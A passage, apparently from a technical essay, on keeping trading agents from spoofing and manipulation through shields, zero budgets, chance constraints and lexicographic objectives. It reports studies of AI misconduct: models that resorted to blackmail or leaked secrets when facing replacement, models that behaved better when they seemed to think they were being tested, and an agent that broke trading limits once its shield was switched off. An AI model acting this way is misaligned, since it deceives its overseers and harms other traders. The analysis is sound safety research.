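With a budget of zero, the agent may take only the actions for which $k_*(s,a) = 0$. A designer can therefore delete every other action from the list available in each state. The agent then maximizes profit over the remaining actions, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraint and no multiplier or shadow price to estimate. The designer no longer needs the standard constrained methods, and so avoids the difficulty that a zero budget creates for their convergence proofs.

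Deletion works when the designer can list the forbidden actions for each state. A *shield* does a similar job from outside the agent. It checks each order the agent proposes and blocks or alters any that break a rule before they reach the market. A firm can put a shield around an agent it didn't train, and a single shield can compare the orders of several agents, which matters if two of them might trade with each other.

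In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) tested a shield in a simulated stock market with two exchanges. Their agent had one day to sell 100,000 shares. Every minute, it chose how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. The shield limited the agent to 10% of the trading on an exchange in any minute and stopped it from offering shares too far below the market price. It cut orders that were too large down to the limit and raised prices that were too low.

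Over 100 simulated days, the shielded agent never broke the limits, while an agent without a shield broke them an average of 1.7 times a day. The shielded agent sold at an average cost of 2.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the starting price, compared with 2.05 for the unshielded agent. The difference is about 100 dollars on a ten-million-dollar order and was not statistically significant. The shielded agent's results also varied less from day to day. Both agents did better than a simple schedule that sold the same number of shares every minute, which cost 2.80 basis points.

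Borjigin and He had trained the unshielded agent with penalties for breaking the limits, but it still broke them. They also switched the shield off halfway through some runs. In one of these runs, trading surged on one exchange, and the agent sold up to about 20% of that minute's volume, twice the limit. Evidently, training had not removed the incentive to break the limits, and the shield had been restraining the agent.

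We can learn little about manipulation from this result. A third rule banned *self-trading*, in which a trader creates a false impression of activity by being both buyer and seller. The agent only sold, so it could not have broken this rule. No rule covered spoofing. Selling 15% of a minute's volume breaks one of the firm's internal limits but is usually not an offense. The experiment shows that a shield can enforce a numerical limit on single orders at little cost, but a shield against spoofing would need a rule about sequences of orders.

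### Language models that traded with themselves

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, includes something closer to manipulation. It gave two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, honest jobs in a simulated market. One job was to buy 40 lots cheaply, and the other was market making. The model saw the state of the market once a minute for 12 minutes and replied with its orders.

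Some sessions had *gates*, which are shields that can reject an order but not alter it. The gates rejected any order that was more than twice the usual size of the orders waiting at the best price, that would put the agent's orders at a third price level on one side, or that would trade against one of the agent's own orders. Another gate capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side, so that the agent could not get around the size limit by splitting a large order. When a gate rejected an order, the agent was told why and could try something else.

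Neither model broke a conduct rule while buying. As a market maker without gates, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. These trades happened when a new order crossed one of its old ones, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number to 2 of 30, and gates reduced it to zero with or without the reminder. Across both versions of the instructions, the gates also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (purchases it matched with sales) by about 15%.

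The zero is less informative than it looks. A detector reported an alert whenever the agent appeared on both sides of a trade, but the gate had already rejected every order that could lead to such a trade. The detector could not have gone off, whatever the model tried to do. Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for large misleading displays of orders. Let $D$ be the usual size of the orders waiting at the best price, and treat it as constant for simplicity. The gate limits the agent's total on one side to $mD$, and the detector gives an alert at $kD$. Orders can shrink after the gate admits them, as they fill or the agent cancels them, but they cannot grow, so

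$$\text{agent's waiting orders} \le mD < kD \quad \text{whenever } m < k$$

In the experiment, $m$ was 2 and $k$ was 3, which guaranteed zero alerts before anyone placed an order. The zero count therefore measures how strict the gate is and gives no evidence about whether the detector is accurate or whether the agent would behave well without the gate.

The same caution applies to any agent with a budget of zero. If the designer has deleted the forbidden actions, the firm's records will show no violations of the kind the designer had in mind, and they will not count other kinds. Borjigin and He propose that a firm give regulators a cryptographic proof that its agent obeyed every rule, without revealing its trades, but they only simulated this step. Even a real proof would cover only the rules on volume, price and self-trading.

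### Whether zero is achievable

An engineer could object that nobody knows how to train an agent that never breaks the law. Hernandez Delgado cites tests by Anthropic in which 16 leading models worked in simulated companies. When its goals conflicted with the company's, or when it faced replacement, every major model sometimes resorted to conduct such as blackmail or leaking secrets, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly helped. Other studies the paper cites found models that behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. The paper calls the resulting risk "performative compliance". An agent might trade honestly in every test and begin to spoof once in use.

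This is good evidence against relying on an agent's training. It is weaker evidence against a budget of zero, because a shield doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. In Borjigin and He's experiment, the agent never exceeded the limit while its shield was in place, but did so soon after losing it. The objection also applies to any other budget, since training that can't guarantee zero violations can't guarantee an average of five either.

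A shield has its own weakness because someone has to write its rules. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent trained to satisfy the letter of the law may adopt the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. Nandi and colleagues found examples in their simulator, where an automated search produced order sequences that benefited from moving the price without triggering any conduct rule. Following the law's purpose instead requires judgment about what the law is for, which brings back the old difficulty of training. A budget of zero therefore completely bans whatever $c$ counts, which includes manipulation only to the extent that $c$ captures it.

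If honest trading carries any unavoidable chance of an accidental violation that counts against the budget, an agent with a budget of zero can comply only by not trading. A budget of 0.01 would still allow some trading. But many of these accidents should not count as violations. The American ban on spoofing covers only orders that a trader places intending to cancel them, so an honest order that the trader cancels after a sudden price change isn't spoofing, and the definition of $c$ should exclude it.

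This reply depends on how well the designer can tell the two cases apart, and a detector will sometimes confuse them. Any definition may also leave a tiny risk of a real violation, and an agent that refuses every such risk will be unable to act.

### Violations while the agent is learning

The equivalence at zero applies to a finished policy, but an agent first has to learn that policy. Castellano and colleagues point out that methods based on expected cost typically guarantee compliance only in the long run and may allow an unlimited number of violations during learning.

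The Lagrangian method shows why. With $d = 0$ its price for violations can never fall, because the average number of violations is never below the budget. If training starts at $\lambda = 0$ and updates the price after each year, the rule reduces to

$$\lambda = \eta \times (\text{total violations so far})$$

In the 250-day example, $\lambda$ has to reach 40,000 dollars before spoofing becomes unprofitable. If each violation raises $\lambda$ by 10 dollars, that takes 4,000 days of spoofing, or 16 years of trading days. If the designer also counts unavoidable accidents as violations, $\lambda$ keeps rising after the spoofing has stopped, until no trading is worthwhile for the agent.

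A designer can shorten this period by starting with a very high penalty. The agent would still commit violations while exploring, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try an action to learn its penalty. In a live market, each try would be a real order that other people might react to. Article 15 covers attempts at manipulation, and its wording has no exception for an agent that is still learning.

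One answer is to train in a simulator, where there is nobody to deceive. Borjigin and He trained their agent on 4,000 simulated days. The method of Castellano and colleagues also needs a simulator or something like it, because it learns which actions are dangerous by sampling every action in every state. It only has to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so it needs relatively little data. Even so, with 20 states, six actions and a rarest outcome that occurs once in a thousand tries, being 99% sure of finding every possible outcome requires about 13,000 samples of each action in each state by their formula, including the actions that turn out to be violations.

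However, simulators are imperfect and markets change. Borjigin and He expect that a firm would keep retraining its agent on new data, and an agent that keeps experimenting in a live market may rediscover spoofing there. It is better to put the shield or the shortened list of actions in place before the first live order, so that the agent can experiment freely among permitted actions. This works for rules that the designer can write down in advance, such as the ban on self-trading, and nobody needs to learn those rules from violations. Learning in a live market still risks conduct that the designer didn't foresee, and a positive budget would not reduce that risk.

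### What honest traders pay

The last objection is that strict rules also stop honest trades. If honest income fell by the same 15% that Nandi and colleagues reported for fills, the firm in the 250-day example would lose 375,000 of its 2.5 million dollars in honest income a year. That is more than the 200,000 dollars it gives up by not spoofing on five days. A firm with no wish to spoof could therefore have a strong reason to resist a badly designed ban. Other traders would also lose, because they would have fewer people to trade with if market makers traded less.

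The researchers also ran simple scripted traders through the gates. Limiting the orders on each side to twice the usual size had almost no effect on small market makers, or on traders working through a large order in small pieces. One patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, but its profit did not detectably change. When they halved the limit, the large market makers could hardly trade. Borjigin and He found a similar pattern. Their agent's cost rose from about 2.15 to 3.5 basis points when they tightened the volume limit from 10% to 5%, and loosening it beyond 30% made little difference.

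Most of this cost comes from rules other than the ban itself. The gates rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders, but only 16 would have traded against Sonnet's other orders. Another 63 broke the limit on price levels, a rough precaution against misleading displays that also catches ordinary market makers who quote at several prices. A firm could keep the ban on self-trading, relax the limit on price levels, and recover much of the lost business without permitting any violation it can identify.

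Raising the budget would be a poor way to get the same relief. If $c$ counts every order at a third price level as a violation, the agent will use its allowance on whichever of those orders earn the most, which may be the misleading displays the limit was meant to prevent.

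## The case for limiting the probability of any violation

No shield or training method makes a violation impossible. A shield can crash, a cancellation can reach the exchange too late, and a rule can contain an unnoticed mistake. Engineers in other dangerous fields accept this and try to keep the probability of failure small. Aviation regulators expect the makers of large aircraft to show that each kind of catastrophic system failure would occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Mars rovers. One mistake can end a mission, so NASA's engineers want a high probability of safety rather than safety "on average".

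A trading firm could similarly require that its agent have at most a 1% chance of committing any violation in a year. This is the joint chance constraint described earlier, and it excludes many policies that a limit on the average permits. The three agents that tied for the best score under a budget of five had 100%, 99.4% and 2% chances of spoofing at least once in a year, so a 1% limit rules out all of them.

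Averages hide bad episodes in real training runs too. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard constrained algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with the usual budget of 25. In the worst tenth of test episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. On one task, however, one algorithm's average cost was 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

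### Daily and yearly limits

A designer can also apply a chance constraint to each step separately. If $A_t$ is the event that the agent commits a violation on day $t$, the two versions are:

$$\text{per step: } \Pr_{\pi}(A_t) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \Pr_{\pi}(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{250}) \le \delta$$

Limiting the probability of a violation at each step is much weaker than limiting the joint probability of any violation. Suppose an agent picks one trading day at random each year and spoofs on that day. Its chance of spoofing on any particular day is 0.4%, so it meets a daily limit of 1%, yet it breaks the law every year. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use the joint definition in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* and point out that it is stricter than an earlier definition that considered each moment separately.

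A joint constraint needs an end date. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a system that runs forever will, under mild assumptions, eventually fail, so no limit below 100% would be achievable. A year is a natural choice for a trading firm, but the risk keeps growing after that. If the chance of a violation is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one violation in ten years is 9.6%.

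### From a count to a probability

The earlier inequality between the probability of any violation and the expected number of violations has a short proof. Wachi and colleagues derive it in their survey from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. For two days,

$$\Pr(A_1 \cup A_2) = \Pr(A_1) + \Pr(A_2) - \Pr(A_1 \cap A_2) \le \Pr(A_1) + \Pr(A_2)$$

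because the sum counts a year with violations on both days twice. The same reasoning extends to 250 days. Write $\mathbf{1}_{A_t}$ for a number that is 1 if the agent commits a violation on day $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \le \sum_{t=1}^{250} \Pr_{\pi}(A_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{250} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{1}_{A_t}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]$$

An expected count of at most $\delta$ therefore implies a violation probability of at most $\delta$, whether or not the days are independent.

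The converse is false. An agent that spoofs on all 250 days of one year in a hundred has a violation probability of 1% and an expected count of 2.5. The exact relationship is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = \Pr_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

where the last term is the average number of violations in years that have any. A chance constraint limits how often such years occur and does nothing about how bad they are.

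This makes the joint chance constraint an odd one out among the seven formulations in the survey:

| Formulation | What it would require of a trading agent |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average total cost for the year stays within a limit |
| State constraint | The average number of visits to forbidden states in a year stays within a limit |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability of any visit to a forbidden state in a year stays within a limit |
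| Expected cost at each step | The average cost on each day stays within that day's limit |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | The total cost for the year never exceeds a limit |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | The cost on any day never exceeds a single limit |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, varying limit | The cost on any day never exceeds that day's limit |

Wachi and colleagues prove that a designer can rewrite either kind of yearly average as a set of limits on expected daily cost. They also prove that almost-sure limits that vary from day to day can express the other two almost-sure formulations. They have no such translation for the joint chance constraint and can only replace it with a stricter limit on the expected number of violations.

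The replacement is attractive because limiting the probability directly is hard. An algorithm that learns only whether a year contained any violation gets very little information from each year. When the probability is near a 1% limit, about 99 of every 100 simulated years contain no violation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this signal as extremely sparse.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much protection the replacement gives. For a 1% limit over 250 days, their method assigns a cost of $1 - 0.01/250$ to a day with a violation and $-0.01/250$ to a day without one, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. Negative costs were a danger under a budget of zero, but here they supply the budget. The $-0.01/250$ terms add up to $-0.01$ over 250 days, so the requirement is the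 same as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le 0.01$, and the probability of any violation is at most 1%. Paternain and colleagues had already proved this version.

The newer result covers *discounting*, in which the algorithm multiplies the cost on each successive day by another factor of $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. Violations late in the year then count for less. With discounting, the guarantee weakens from $\delta$ to $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

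$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{250} \sum_{k=0}^{249} \gamma^{-k}$$

The 1% limit becomes 1.14% if $\gamma$ is 0.999 and 4.5% if $\gamma$ is 0.99, a common setting. An agent could reach 4.5% by spoofing only on the last day of the year, when the algorithm counts a violation at about 8% of its full weight. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by dividing the budget by $\kappa(\gamma)$. Mestres and colleagues stress that even the exact version works in only one direction, so some policies meet the probability limit but fail the limit on the count.

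### One draw, then 250 days

In the 250-day example, those policies are the profitable ones. With a 1% limit on the chance of any spoofing in a year, the agent can spoof in at most one year in a hundred. Its profit is highest if it spoofs on every day of that year:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = 0.01 \times 250 = 2.5 \qquad\qquad 2{,}500{,}000 + 40{,}000 \times 2.5 = 2{,}600{,}000$$

Under the best policy, one random draw on the first morning decides whether the agent trades honestly all year (99% probability) or spoofs every day (1%). The extra 100,000 dollars is half of what a budget of five would allow.

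An agent with no memory can't do this. It has to spoof with the same probability every day, and the yearly limit keeps that probability to about 0.004%. Its expected gain from spoofing is about 400 dollars. If the agent can remember whether it has already spoofed this year, its expected gain rises to about 50,000 dollars, because it can start spoofing with the same daily probability and then continue until the end of the year. An agent that can also observe the date can choose at random on the first day whether to spoof all year, which raises its expected gain to the full 100,000 dollars.

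The reason is that only the first violation is penalized. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) turns a limit on probability into an ordinary additive cost by adding to the state a marker that equals 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other moment. In the example, the multiplier on that cost is $10 million, the profit added by a full year of spoofing. The agent therefore incurs a $10 million penalty on the first day it spoofs and no penalty on the other 249.

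Schmid and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The best policy for a joint chance constraint must track whether a violation has occurred, and after the first one it optimizes its main objective as if the constraint didn't exist. In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay out of a forbidden area with probability 90%. Under a method based on Boole's inequality, which penalizes every moment in the area, the vehicle left as fast as possible after entering. Under the best policy for the chance constraint, it kept driving through, and it did better on its main objective on average with the same 90% probability of staying out.

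Schmid and colleagues' second simulation concerned a fishery that had to preserve a minimum stock of fish with probability 75%. When the stock was already in danger, the best policy was to try to catch whatever remained. The Boole-based method's strategy was to protect the fish until near the end and then deliberately crash the population, when little time remained to incur further costs. Schmid and colleagues call the policies from joint chance constraints "controversial" and write that the formulation suits problems in which the constraint becomes redundant after one violation. A constraint against driving off a cliff may become redundant once a rover has fallen, but a ban on spoofing still matters after the first violation because a second day of spoofing harms a new set of traders.

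*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, among policies that depend only on the current state, an optimal one can choose between two actions in each state by tossing a weighted coin. It also proves that the coin is unnecessary when the permitted probability of a violation is zero.

A real training run might never find the year-long draw. Many trading agents receive only recent market data, and under a 1% limit such an agent might behave much like the one with no memory. But a designer who relies on this is assuming that the agent has no information about whether it has already spoofed, and its cash balance or stock could reveal that. And a firm that uses a mixture of its saved policies makes the draw itself, even if no single agent learns to.

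### Limiting the bad years

The simplest fix is to return to an ordinary budget of 0.01, which also limits the probability of any violation to 1%. The agent still uses the whole budget, for the same expected gain of 400 dollars.

Another option is to limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost in a chosen percentage of the worst episodes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents early training methods for both CVaR limits and chance constraints. At 1%, CVaR is the average number of spoofing days in the worst 1% of years. The agent with the 1% draw has a CVaR of 250, so a limit of five would rule it out. By itself, however, that limit would allow an agent to spoof on five days *every* year, because its worst years would be no worse than the others.

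A limit below one does prevent this. The number of spoofing days is a whole number, so the worst 1% of years can average less than one only if some of them have no spoofing. Spoofing then occurs in fewer than 1% of years, and CVaR equals the expected count divided by 0.01. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the general inequality, in which CVaR is at most the expected cost divided by the share of worst outcomes being averaged. A CVaR limit of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to an expected budget of 0.005.

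*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses a third kind of limit, which requires the total cost to stay below a cap with high probability. This limit is worse for enforcing a ban on manipulation if the cap is above zero. Suppose the agent may exceed five spoofing days in at most 1% of years. Under the most profitable policy, it spoofs on five days in 99% of years and on all 250 trading days in the other 1%.

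Combining the 1% limit with a hard cap on the count does work. The agent may then spoof in at most 1% of years and never on more than five days. The designer can enforce the cap by adding Castellano and colleagues' remaining-budget counter to the state.

| Limit | Most profitable policy | Expected spoofing days a year | Expected gain from spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any spoofing in at most 1% of years | 1% draw, then all 250 days | 2.5 | 100,000 dollars |
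| More than five days in at most 1% of years | Five days in 99% of years, 250 in the rest | 7.45 | 298,000 dollars |
| Worst 1% of years average at most five days | Five days every year | 5 | 200,000 dollars |
| Any spoofing in at most 1% of years, and never more than five days | 1% draw, then five days | 0.05 | 2,000 dollars |

The combined limit repairs the arithmetic, although the agent's five days are still deliberate and still fall wherever they pay best.

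Whether training can meet such limits without ruining the agent's performance seems to depend on the task. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on robots in dense fields of hazards, the robots stopped achieving their goals before the worst episodes came within the budget. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, tightening the constraints brought the worst episodes within the budget without hurting performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the method works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. An agent with a profitable honest business probably meets that condition. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained would not, because moving the price was its only source of profit.

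### A thousand agents

A firm may run many agents, and a limit on each one says little about the firm. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of spoofing in a year, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

On average, ten of them spoof all year. The firm's expected gain is 100 million dollars, although every agent meets its limit.

The firm could set the 1% limit for all its agents together. By Boole's inequality, it is enough to limit each agent to 0.001%, even if the agents influence one another. But a firm that optimized all 1,000 agents under a single limit could profit more by having them share one random draw. They would all trade honestly in 99 years out of 100 and all spoof every day in the other year. The expected gain would again be 100 million dollars. Moving the limit from the agent to the firm therefore only concentrates the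 manipulation in one year, when its effect on the market would presumably be worst.

Small risks also add up across an industry. If 100 firms each had an independent 1% chance of manipulating the market in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%.

### Testing an agent against the limit

A probability limit has a practical advantage in that a firm can test it statistically. Suppose the firm runs the finished agent through $n$ independent simulated years and finds no violation. If the true chance of a violation in a year is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true chance is below $p$, the firm needs this probability to be at most 5%:

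$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation in any year is below 1%, a firm needs 299 years without a violation. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 years, or about 47,000 if one violation occurs in that time.

Collecting this many agent-years is practical in a fast simulator but not in live trading. A firm running 1,000 agents for 30 years would collect 30,000 agent-years, but they would not be independent, because the agents would share software and trade in the same markets. Simulated years may not be independent either if the simulator keeps reusing a small set of historical days.

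The test years also have to be new. If a firm tests 20 different agents, each with a true violation rate of exactly one in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Lu and Yi guard against a related problem by using fresh data to check each policy their second algorithm accepts.

They also show that certifying an agent takes more data the closer it is to its limit. In their setting, the amount needed grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin between the permitted probability and the true one, so halving the margin quadruples the data. A profit-seeking agent leaves no margin, because it uses its whole allowance. The designer therefore has to train it to a stricter limit than the one it must meet. The first of Lu and Yi's algorithms does this, and marks the problem as unresolved if no policy meets the stricter limit.

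A clean test is evidence only about the simulated market. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, spoofing is profitable because other traders react to the balance of waiting buy and sell orders. If a simulator's traders ignore that balance, an agent that spoofs only when it is profitable would pass a test of 30,000 simulated years or longer, yet could begin spoofing on its first day in a real market.

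### Where the law accepts a probability

Some laws set probability levels. Under the international Basel standards, banks that use their own models for market risk estimate a daily loss that their actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then compare the estimate with about 250 days of results. An accurate model would produce 2.5 excess losses on average. Up to four bring no penalty, five or more require the bank to hold more capital, and ten or more lead the supervisor to presume that the model is faulty. European insurers must hold enough capital to keep their chance of failing within a year to at most 1 in 200.

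The bank capital rule's resemblance to a yearly limit on spoofing is mostly superficial. A bank tries to avoid large losses, and their timing depends on the market. The rule determines how much capital the bank needs in case they happen, and a loss above the estimate isn't an offense. A spoofing agent chooses when to spoof, and other traders lose money as a result.

Banking also shows a weakness in limits of this form. A trader can keep the 1% figure low by selling protection against rare crashes, which earns a small, steady income but loses an enormous amount on the few days the figure leaves out. The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, later based the capital calculation on expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, partly because the older measure did not show how large the losses beyond its threshold could be. The agent that spoofs for a whole year exploits the same weakness,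 since a limit on the probability of any violation does not restrict the size of the violation.

Bans on conduct have no comparable allowance. Article 15 and the American spoofing ban do not set a probability with which a trader must comply. European law does refer to likelihood in its definition of manipulation, but this widens the ban, since an order can count as manipulation if it is merely *likely* to mislead. A trader who decided at random each January whether to spoof all year, with a 1% chance of doing so, would still break the law in any year they spoofed.

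A chance constraint therefore does little to close the gap when used as the training objective. It counts a crashed shield and a planned year of spoofing as the same event, and an agent that maximizes profit will choose the spoofing. The constraint is much more useful for testing an agent that the firm has trained with a budget of zero. The one in 10,000 figure is then an estimate of how often the system fails despite that training. If a violation appears in the 30,000 simulated years, the firm should find its cause before the agent trades, even if the measured rate is still below the limit.

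## The case for ranking compliance above profit

Any finite penalty also leaves manipulation worthwhile when the profit is large enough. If the designer of the 250-day agent subtracts a million dollars from its reward for each spoofing day, the agent still spoofs on a day when a false price would earn it two million. A larger penalty only raises the profit above which the agent will spoof.

The argument for ranking compliance above profit is that no amount of profit makes manipulation legal. Article 15 has no exception for large profits, and a larger profit would not have given Coscia a better defense. A training objective that matches the law should not let profit make up for manipulation either. A *lexicographic objective* meets this requirement because it ranks goals so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which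 "azure" precedes "baby" because their first letters differ, whatever letters follow.

If avoiding violations ranks above profit, a policy $\pi$ beats another policy $\pi'$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[N], \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[N] \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]$$

The designer doesn't have to choose a number. In the 250-day example, honest trading wins, as it does under a budget of zero.

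Ranking compliance above profit differs from setting a manipulation budget of zero when no policy can guarantee zero violations. Suppose an agent takes over from a program that crashed and left large orders in the market, and there is a 1% chance that the connection fails before the agent can withdraw them. No policy can then meet a budget of zero, but an agent that ranks compliance first still has a best policy, which is to withdraw the orders as quickly as it can and consider profit only after that.

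### Utility without the continuity axiom

Economists usually describe preferences with a single number, called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in the 1940s. They proved that people choose as if they were maximizing the average of one such number if their preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: they can compare any two gambles.
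2. Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity implies that enough extra profit can make up for some risk of manipulation. Let A be an honest year that earns three million dollars, B an honest year that earns 2.5 million, and C a year with spoofing in it. Continuity requires some probability of C at which a gamble between A and C is as attractive as B. At that probability, the extra half a million dollars makes up for the risk of spoofing. No such probability exists for someone who treats the ban as absolute.

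In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without the continuity axiom. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order from first to last (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). Ordinary utility is the special case in which the list has one entry.

No single numerical score can rank policies first by their probability of a violation and then by profit. Each probability would need its own stretch of the number line, running from the score of the least profitable policy with that probability to the score of the most profitable. No two stretches could overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other stretch contained. But there are more probabilities between zero and one than fractions, so the stretches can't all fit.

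Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and his co-authors add an axiom called "Safety First", which reduces it to two numbers. They single out one unsafe outcome, $o^{\dagger}$, and require that for all safe gambles $p$ and $q$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. They prove that an agent with these preferences first compares the probability of staying safe, and looks at expected reward only if those probabilities are equal.

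In the paper's extension to sequences of events, an unsafe event ends the sequence, and nothing after it has any value. An agent with this objective would be indifferent between one day of spoofing and 250. A limit on the probability of any violation has the same weakness. A designer can avoid this by ranking policies on the expected *number* of violations. The paper's more general theorem allows this, with each violation subtracting one from the first number on the list.

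Shakerinava and colleagues also compare ranked problems with CMDPs. If later steps count for less, a ranked problem always has a best policy that needs no random choices and is best from every starting state. The best policy for a CMDP may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts, because CMDPs violate independence as well as continuity.

The 250-day agent with a budget of five, for example, prefers an honest year to a year of daily spoofing, because 250 violations exceed the budget. By independence, it should also prefer a certain honest year to a gamble with a 98% chance of an honest year and a 2% chance of a spoofing year. But it prefers the gamble, which meets the budget with an average of five violations and earns 200,000 dollars more on average. An agent that ranks compliance above profit rejects the gamble because five expected violations are worse than none. For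 the same reason, it rejects every policy in the earlier sections that meets the budget by averaging a year of spoofing with many honest ones.

A ranking isn't always necessary. Shakerinava and his co-authors accept that an ordinary reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. In the 250-day example, any penalty above 40,000 dollars a day produces honest trading. The ranking is useful when the designer can't predict how much manipulation might earn, which seems to be the case in most markets.

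### Training an agent on ranked goals

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of training methods. In the simpler one, applied to trading, the agent would keep two estimates for every action it could take, one of future violations and one of future profit. It would then choose as follows:

1. Find the action with the fewest expected violations.
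2. Discard every action that is worse than this by more than a small tolerance, $\tau$.
3. Take the most profitable of the remaining actions.
4. Update both estimates after seeing the result.

A 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári is the special case with $\tau = 0$. Skalse and his co-authors prove that their version converges to the best ranked policy. Among other conditions, the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which for a trading agent includes the manipulative ones. They do not guarantee safety during learning.

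Another condition is that $\tau$ be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. A designer generally can't know that difference in advance, and it may be tiny. If an honest trading day has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accidental violation and an idle day has none, $\tau$ has to be below 0.00001. The agent also needs estimates precise enough to detect the difference, but it would see only about ten accidental violations in 4,000 simulated years of honest trading.

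With a larger tolerance, the agent's long-run shortfall on the top goal is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times the tolerance, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With a tolerance of 0.01, an agent could place one order a day, each with a 0.9% chance of counting as manipulation, and have 2.25 expected violations over 250 days.

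The other family is for policies that a neural network represents directly. It first reduces violations as far as it can, then maximizes profit while keeping violations no more than a tolerance $\tau$ above the level it reached. It enforces this limit with Lagrange multipliers, so violations again have a shadow price. The tolerance has to be positive for the same reason that a budget of zero is awkward for constrained methods, and the program shrinks it toward zero during training. In effect, the agent trains on a CMDP whose budget the program computes and keeps tightening.

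Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three constrained algorithms on three simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to cross a grid to a goal without entering unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The safest algorithm was one of theirs, but it earned no reward. Two of their other algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as the better of the constrained algorithms. Ranking safety above reward therefore doesn't have to ruin performance, but an agent that follows the ranking strictly enough may abandon its task.

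Another task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. Every algorithm crashed about as often as a driver who acted at random, but the ranked agents learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and his co-authors regard this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on its first goal at least improves on its second. At a trading firm, the same kind of failure would be alarming, because an agent that couldn't learn to tell manipulation from honest trading would treat the two as tied on compliance and choose whichever earned more.

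### A ranking that kept its budget

One way to avoid experimenting in a live market is to train only on recorded data, as Yang, Liu and colleagues did in *LexiSafe* (2026). *LexiSafe* first trains a neural network to keep the constraint cost low, then trains the same network to earn more reward. A Lagrange multiplier in the reward phase keeps the network from forgetting what it learned about safety. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behavior throughout, because the data contain little information about actions that nobody took.

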